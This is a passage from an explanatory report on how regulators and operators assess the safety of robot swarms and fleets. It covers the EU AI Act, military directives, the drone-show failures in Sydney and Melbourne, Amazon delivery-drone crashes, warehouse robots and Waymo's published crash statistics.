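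As adopted in 2024, the EU AI Act treats AI in a machine as high-risk if it serves as a safety component and the machine needs an independent assessment under the machinery rules. The manufacturer must then provide, among other things, a risk management process, records of the training data, technical documentation, logging and human oversight.

The table applies the 2023 regulation and the 2024 text of the Act to three designs for a warehouse robot.

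| Learned part | Independent assessment because of the learning? | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Route planner, with a certified scanner to stop the robot | No | Probably not |
| Fixed network that detects people and triggers braking | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" | Depends on the same question |
| Network that detects people and keeps learning | Yes | Yes |

The two laws therefore give manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function. Neither sets a method for assessing how a fleet of robots with learned controllers behaves as a group.

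The AI Act's duties on such machines were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest. For drones covered by EU aviation law, future aviation rules must take the Act's requirements into account instead of applying them directly. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Military swarms

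The US Department of Defense governs autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09, which it revised in January 2023. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Many autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The directive also calls for hardware and software checks, realistic operational tests, and further tests after changes to the system.

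The directive covers learned control as well as hand-written software. It sets no limit on the number of weapons per person, and so does not define what human judgement means when one operator launches 50 drones. The first version, from 2012, already called for testers to analyse unanticipated emergent behaviour, but did not specify an acceptable failure rate.

The UK Military Aviation Authority relies on safety cases, in which the commander or official responsible for an aircraft has to show that its risk to life is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. The authority's 2025 notice on AI addresses learned components, but the developer of a swarm would still have to make the safety case for the swarm as a whole.

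No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November to start developing rules, after 13 years of discussion. Experts have two years to draft a text, but the governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

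The Geneva decision places no new duties on developers yet. The debate is mainly about human control of force and protecting civilians, so even a strict treaty might not require evidence that drones in a swarm can avoid one another.

### Operational limits or performance-based approval

Regulators justify limits on the grounds that each operation has its own hazards. According to the FAA's *Part 107 Waiver Section Specific Evaluation Information*, evaluators consider the aircraft, the location, the unique hazards and the applicant's measures against them. The agency argues that waivers also let it respond quickly to new technology and to experience from earlier flights. Limits have a further advantage when the controller is learned, because a fence around an empty field protects people outside it even if the developer's collision estimate is wrong by a factor of 100, as long as the drones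 stay inside.

Industry groups object to the cost and delay. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the main US trade association for uncrewed vehicles, describes existing approvals for flight beyond the pilot's line of sight as a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has limited growth. The staffing requirements alone can be large. With a limit of five drones per pilot and at least one observer for each group, an operator flying 100 drones needs 20 pilots and at least 20 observers. If one coordinator could safely manage 20 drones, five people would be enough.

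In Europe, Mobility Alliance (2025) proposes rule changes between 2026 and 2029 that would let operators expand flights beyond the pilot's sight in stages. AUVSI wants approval to be based on performance, with the regulator setting the required result and the operator choosing how to achieve it. This would reward developers for building safer controllers, whereas fixed limits apply equally to good and poor ones.

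The industry is divided over more automation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reviewed comments on the proposed Part 108 and reports that many operators objected to its restrictions on manual control. Drone associations also asked for a simple way to move from existing waivers to the new rules, with credit for safe operation so far.

A learned swarm should get less credit for earlier flights if the operator has since retrained the policy, or if those flights had an observer watching and a pilot ready to intervene.

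Performance-based approval also needs an agreed way to measure performance, which doesn't yet exist for controllers trained as a team. Until it does, safety has to depend largely on limits on people, places and numbers, and it makes sense to relax these in steps as evidence builds up. SORA already allows a version of this. An operator could start by flying the ten drones over a closed site, where the ground score is only 1, and use those flights as part of the evidence for the country bridge and later the town.

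## What have swarms and fleets in service shown?

Commercial fleets log far more flights and miles than research tests, so their records could provide some of the missing evidence. But a good safety record is evidence for a learned controller only if that controller was responsible for safety. In drone shows and warehouses, fixed routes, fences and emergency stops provide most of the safety. Robotaxis rely much more on learned software, but they don't act as a swarm.

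### The Vivid Sydney drone show

On the evening of 25 May 2026, about 1,000 drones were forming a double helix over Cockle Bay for the Vivid Sydney festival when some drifted out of position. Of the 89 that came down, 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on the boardwalk (DroneXL, 2026). No one was injured, because the organisers had kept spectators back from the water.

In SBS News' *The 'anomaly' that derailed Vivid Sydney's biggest-ever drone show*, the operator, Skymagic, explained that the radio environment changed after take-off, which made the drones' positions less accurate. Some drones began emergency landings. Others reached the geofence, where they shut down and fell so that they would stay inside the safety zone. Skymagic said the problem had not appeared in testing, rehearsal or the checks just before take-off, and that the interference was not deliberate.

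The ATSB (2026), Australia's transport safety investigator, expected to complete its report in the last quarter of the year. Until the report is published, the public explanation comes from the operator, Skymagic. The company has not publicly identified the source of the radio change or explained why it brought down 89 drones and not the other 900 or so.

Nothing published so far indicates that the drones used learned control. A 9 News report transcribed by Cockatoo describes them as pre-programmed. Each drone holds formation by comparing its position with its assigned point and correcting the difference, using satellite positioning and a link to the ground. The emergency landing and the shutdown at the geofence were also pre-programmed.

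DroneXL doubts that the change was unforeseeable, since a harbour is full of phones, marine radios and public Wi-Fi. A better survey might have revealed the risk, but no survey can rule out interference that starts after take-off. The drones therefore needed a safe response to losing track of their positions. Their response was safe for people because the area below was empty.

### The official findings from Melbourne

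In July 2023, 427 of 500 show drones fell into Victoria Harbour in Melbourne. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, attributes the loss to wind. The wind exceeded the drones' limit of 8 metres per second (15.6 knots) shortly after launch, and reached more than twice that limit as they flew to the show area.

The pilot had measured wind of up to 14 knots, but only at ground level. The control station displayed the wind speed affecting the drones, but the pilot didn't know about that display, and the software had no alarm for wind above the limit.

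These drones had no learned controller and no sensors for avoiding one another. Each flew its own list of timed waypoints, with a minimum spacing of about 1.5 m, so safety depended on every drone following its waypoints on time. The control station issued a "too far" warning when a drone was more than 0.8 m from its target. But the drones were 0.36 m wide, so two neighbours at the minimum spacing would touch if each drifted 0.57 m towards the other, which was too little to trigger the warning.

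The failure developed faster than the pilot could manage it. Fifteen seconds after the first drone took off, 45 drones were out of position, but the swarm still moved automatically towards the show area. The pilot's first order to hold position had no effect because the pilot hadn't selected any drones to receive it. The second reached every drone still connected, but less than a minute later the control station lost contact with almost 400 drones within 20 seconds. If the pilot had ordered the whole swarm back to the launch site, drones without avoidance sensors would probably have collided on the way.

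A safety filter might have prevented some of the collisions in Melbourne, but a drone that is too weak to hold its position in the wind may also be too weak to carry out the filter's corrections. In Sydney, the position data was unreliable, so a filter that used it would have calculated the wrong distances. A learned controller with the same motors and position data would have faced both problems.

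Drones on fixed flight paths can still injure the audience. DroneXL reports that drones fell into the crowd at a holiday show in Orlando in December 2024, and a seven-year-old boy needed emergency surgery. US investigators traced the failure to a failed data transfer and misaligned positions.

After the Sydney failure, the Australian academics Luis Mejias and Jonathan Roberts argued in *A Mass Drone Failure in Australia Actually Shows How They Work* (2026) that industry and regulators concentrate on preventing failures and say far less about what an aircraft should do after one. A show drone can often come straight down, but a delivery drone over a city has to find a clear landing place and reach it, perhaps while already faulty.

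### Delivery drones on coordinated routes

Delivery companies can keep their drones apart by coordinating routes before takeoff. In the Dallas–Fort Worth area, Flytrex and Wing share flight plans through an automated traffic service, which adjusts the paths to prevent conflicts. McNabb (2026), in *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery*, reports about 8,000 delivery operations in shared airspace in January and February 2026. The companies flew at the same time on 30 of the 31 active days, and Flytrex counted no conflicts.

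If 8,000 independent flights had no conflicts, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about one conflict in 2,700 flights. The actual flights shared the same software and two suburban areas, so the real limit is probably higher. Flytrex's claim that the service deconflicted 100% of flights refers to planned flights. A drone that strayed from its plan could come close to another even if their plans didn't overlap, and the published figures don't include how close the aircraft came. The figures also provide no evidence about learned control, because McNabb's account of the service mentions no learned component.

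Coordinated routes protect a drone only from aircraft that take part. To avoid others, it needs to detect them in flight. GAO, the US government's auditor, lists cameras on the drone or the ground and sensitive microphones among the existing technologies for this. Delivery companies in North Texas use some of these systems and are collecting data on them, but GAO says only that they may help reduce the risk of mid-air collisions. The industry has not settled how much to rely on planning routes in advance and how much on resolving conflicts in flight. Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* (2026) reports that Wing and the helicopter maker Robinson disagree on this.

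### Two drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, according to a factual report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). Amazon's ground crew had checked the area for obstacles at 6:58 a.m. and found none, and the next check was due around midday. Workers put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone, on a route planned at about 200 feet above the ground, struck it at 9:49. The second hit it while the crane operator was still looking into the first impact.

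The wind was calm and visibility was ten miles. FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says the MK30 drone is designed to land when it meets an unexpected obstacle, using an onboard perception system to find a clear spot. The factual report gives no probable cause and does not explain why the first drone failed to avoid the crane. That drone's flight data ended about 150 feet short of the crane, which it would cover in 1.4 seconds at its top speed of 73 mph. The second drone descended from 200 to 60 feet before losing contact, but it is unclear whether this happened before the impact.

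Amazon said its internal review found no fault in the drones or their supporting technology. According to DroneDJ, the company nevertheless added visual inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to "a systemic problem".

Both could be right, because each drone may have worked as designed while the whole operation relied on an obstacle check that was almost three hours old. Keeping the drones apart would not have helped, because the danger to both was the crane. A fleet operator can in principle use one drone's accident to protect the rest, but only if a warning reaches them in time. Here the second drone kept flying towards the crane after the first had hit it.

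### A faulty altitude reading

In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon, while it was testing an upgrade. The NTSB's record of one crash, copied in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*, gives the probable cause as a wrong altitude indication from a recent software update, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. FLYING notes that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day, although Bloomberg had reported that rain interfered with the drones' sensors.

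Amazon's older MK27 drone had a laser sensor that estimated its altitude and two switches that closed when it touched the ground, according to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025). The drone confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed, so a false altitude reading could not confirm one by itself. Amazon's engineers removed the switches when they designed the MK30.

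The change removed evidence that was independent of the altitude estimate. A safety case raises the same concern if its filter and monitor share one position source. The NTSB did not attribute the crash to a learned model, and a hand-written update can put the same fault into every aircraft as easily as a learned one can.

Two MK30s also collided with each other at Pendleton in September 2024, during tests of flight with a failed engine. FLYING gives no cause and does not identify the separation methods in use, so readers cannot tell from its account whether a planned route or an onboard system failed.

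### Warehouse fleets

Warehouse operators run far larger fleets than most drone companies do, and they control the surroundings. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth robot and that DeepFleet would cut the fleet's travel time by 10%. The 10% claim concerns efficiency, and the paper on DeepFleet includes no collision or injury rates.

The DeepFleet paper compares four kinds of model. One predicts each robot's movements from its immediate neighbourhood, and another represents the robots and the floor as a graph. The researchers found these two the most promising, which they attribute partly to how the models capture local interactions. The results are useful evidence about predicting traffic, but they don't show that a network could safely decide which robot may enter a space.

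Suppose a learned scheduler wrongly predicts that an aisle will be clear and sends ten robots into it. If separate software reserves each section of floor for one robot at a time, the robots will queue and be delayed. If the scheduler assigned the space itself, the same mistake could cause a collision. A developer therefore needs to know whether the robots act on the learned output without an independent check.

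People need a different kind of protection. Many of Amazon's robots work on fenced floors, and technicians who enter wear a vest that the robots can detect. Certified scanners can protect people who share space with robots. The scanners and the traffic model need separate evidence, since neither the scanners' certification nor the model's accuracy shows that the other system is safe.

Systems that stop robots to protect people do not guarantee that the robots will never hit one another. In July 2021, a fire broke out at an automated London warehouse run by the online grocer Ocado after three robots collided on its storage grid. A central system directs the robots on these grids. Ocado said at the time that the collision caused the fire but did not explain why the robots had collided, so its statement is little help in judging whether routing, communication or hardware was at fault.

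### Robotaxis and Waymo's safety record

Waymo's driverless taxis are the best-documented case of learned driving software copied across a fleet. Each car drives itself and has to deal with other Waymo cars much as it does with the rest of the traffic, so the fleet doesn't act as a swarm. Its record is evidence of how one learned system performs in many places, but not of how robots perform when they have learned to coordinate as a team.

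Waymo uses learned models to recognise the surroundings, predict how others will move and plan a path. It has described an onboard check that validates the planned path before the car follows it. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) argues that the cars need several kinds of sensor, not just cameras. The crash record reflects all these parts together, so it can't show how safe the learned planner would be without the others.

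In September 2026, Waymo released an analysis of 271 million driverless miles through June. The company calculated that its cars had been involved in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance (Loupia, *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, 2026). Waymo put the reduction at 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026), and Fortune reported the same result in November. The reduction was larger for crashes with pedestrians and cyclists. For serious crashes, Waymo put it at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

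If 841 fewer injury crashes is an 82% reduction, Waymo expected human drivers to have about 1,026 over the same distance and counted about 185 for its own cars. That is 0.68 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an expected 3.8 for human drivers.

Waymo's own count comes from crashes it has to report, but the human figure is an estimate. In earlier studies, the company started from police records for the areas where its cars drive, then raised the total to allow for unreported crashes. This adjustment is reasonable because people often don't report minor injuries. But if the police recorded only two-thirds of human injury crashes, leaving out the adjustment would lower the reduction from 82% to about 73%. Loupia calls the results promising but cautions that they need qualifying because of the method.

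The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, made an independent comparison. The table shows its results, as reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), beside Waymo's.

| | Waymo's analysis | IIHS study |
|---|---:|---:|
| Driverless miles | 271 million | About 50 million |
| Events counted | Injury crashes | Crashes |
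| Waymo cars, per million miles | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Human drivers, per million miles | 3.8 | 4.06 |
| Reduction | 82% | 68% |

The two studies cover different crashes and miles, so both figures could be correct. Both show a large advantage for Waymo. The IIHS result corresponds to about 64 Waymo crashes, and given the random variation in a count that size, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 75%.

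The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the overall result. An average over several cities can hide one where the cars do worse, but a single city has fewer crashes to analyze, and a poor result based on a handful of them can be bad luck. An operator entering a new city would need evidence from similar roads as well as the fleet's average.

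Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, raises the more basic objection that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. The comparison depends on matching the roads, the conditions and the definition of a crash, and small differences in any of these can change the percentage. The differences would have to be very large, and all in the same direction, to eliminate a 68% reduction.

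The record provides weaker evidence about deaths. US driving results in roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 271 million miles of average human driving would involve about three. With so few expected, a difference of one or two deaths could easily be chance. The miles also span many versions of the software, so not all of them test the version now on the road.

### The construction closure

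On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways because several had entered a section closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic (*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, Fortune, November 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. It said the incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

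The 82% figure comes from an analysis of injury crashes, so this does not contradict it. A car that drives onto a closed road without hitting anyone is not counted, even if the same mistake could have been dangerous with workers in the way. An operator who tracked only injuries would not see the problem until someone was hurt.

Several Waymo cars also made the same mistake at the same closure. The cars run largely the same software, so the most likely explanation is a shared weakness. It isn't clear from Fortune's account whether that weakness lay in a learned model, a hand-written rule or outdated map data. Human drivers misread roadworks too, but their habits and experience differ, so one driver's error is a poor guide to what the next will do.

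Shared software also makes the response faster. Waymo could withdraw every car from freeways at once, which no authority could do with a million human drivers who shared a bad habit. On 18 November the cars were still operating on city streets, where they provide more than half a million rides a week. The pause works like a backup controller for the whole fleet because it takes the cars out of the conditions in which the main system has failed, but someone has to notice the failure first.

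### Military swarms

Armed forces have shown that they can launch many drones together, but have published very little about how often those drones fail. In an October 2016 test, three US Navy fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over California. The Department of Defense said the drones made collective decisions, adapted their formations and reorganised themselves when members dropped out. Officials stressed that the drones were not following individual pre-programmed paths, which would distinguish them from drones in light shows.

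The test showed that a large group of drones could coordinate in the air after a difficult launch, but it did not establish a collision rate. This kind of coordination doesn't require learning, because engineers can write local rules by hand. The announcement omitted the number of earlier attempts and the spacing between the drones, which an assessor would need to interpret one successful flight.

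The swarms reported in combat are smaller. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces were using software from a local company, Swarmer, to coordinate drones in attacks. An officer said his unit had used it more than 100 times, usually with three drones. People still decided whether to attack, and the software let the drones divide up the task and adapt to changes such as a low battery.

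If accurate, this is evidence that the system is used regularly outside demonstrations and that software now makes some decisions people used to make. It is weak evidence of reliability, because the officer's account did not include a count of failures, and even 100 independent missions without a collision could not rule out a collision rate as high as 3% per mission. In combat, investigators may also be unable to tell whether a missing drone was shot down, lost its radio link or hit another drone in its group.

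Secrecy explains much of the gap, since test results would reveal weaknesses to an enemy. Armed forces may hold better evidence than they publish. But outsiders can't check whether a swarm's reported autonomy includes learned collision avoidance, or use its missions to support a civilian safety case.

### Which safety functions were learned

The public accounts allow only a rough comparison, because operators seldom describe every part of their software.

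| System | Learned part | Main protection against collisions | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone shows | None reported | Timed flight paths, with a geofence and an empty area below | Official accident investigations |
| Delivery drones | Not identified in the findings on crashes | Coordinated routes, obstacle checks by ground crews and some onboard detection | Company counts and official findings |
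| Warehouse fleets | Traffic forecasts | Central routing, fences and certified stopping systems | Forecast accuracy, with little on collisions |
| Robotaxis | Perception, prediction and planning | The learned driving system, with an onboard check and limits on where it may drive | Crash rates over hundreds of millions of miles |
| Military swarms | Unclear | Mostly unpublished | Demonstrations and accounts from users |

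Only the robotaxis have both a large public record and a learned system that is central to avoiding collisions. That system has to protect each car among other road users, who are mostly human and will often brake or swerve to avoid a crash. Five drones running the same policy have no such help if the policy steers them towards the same point.
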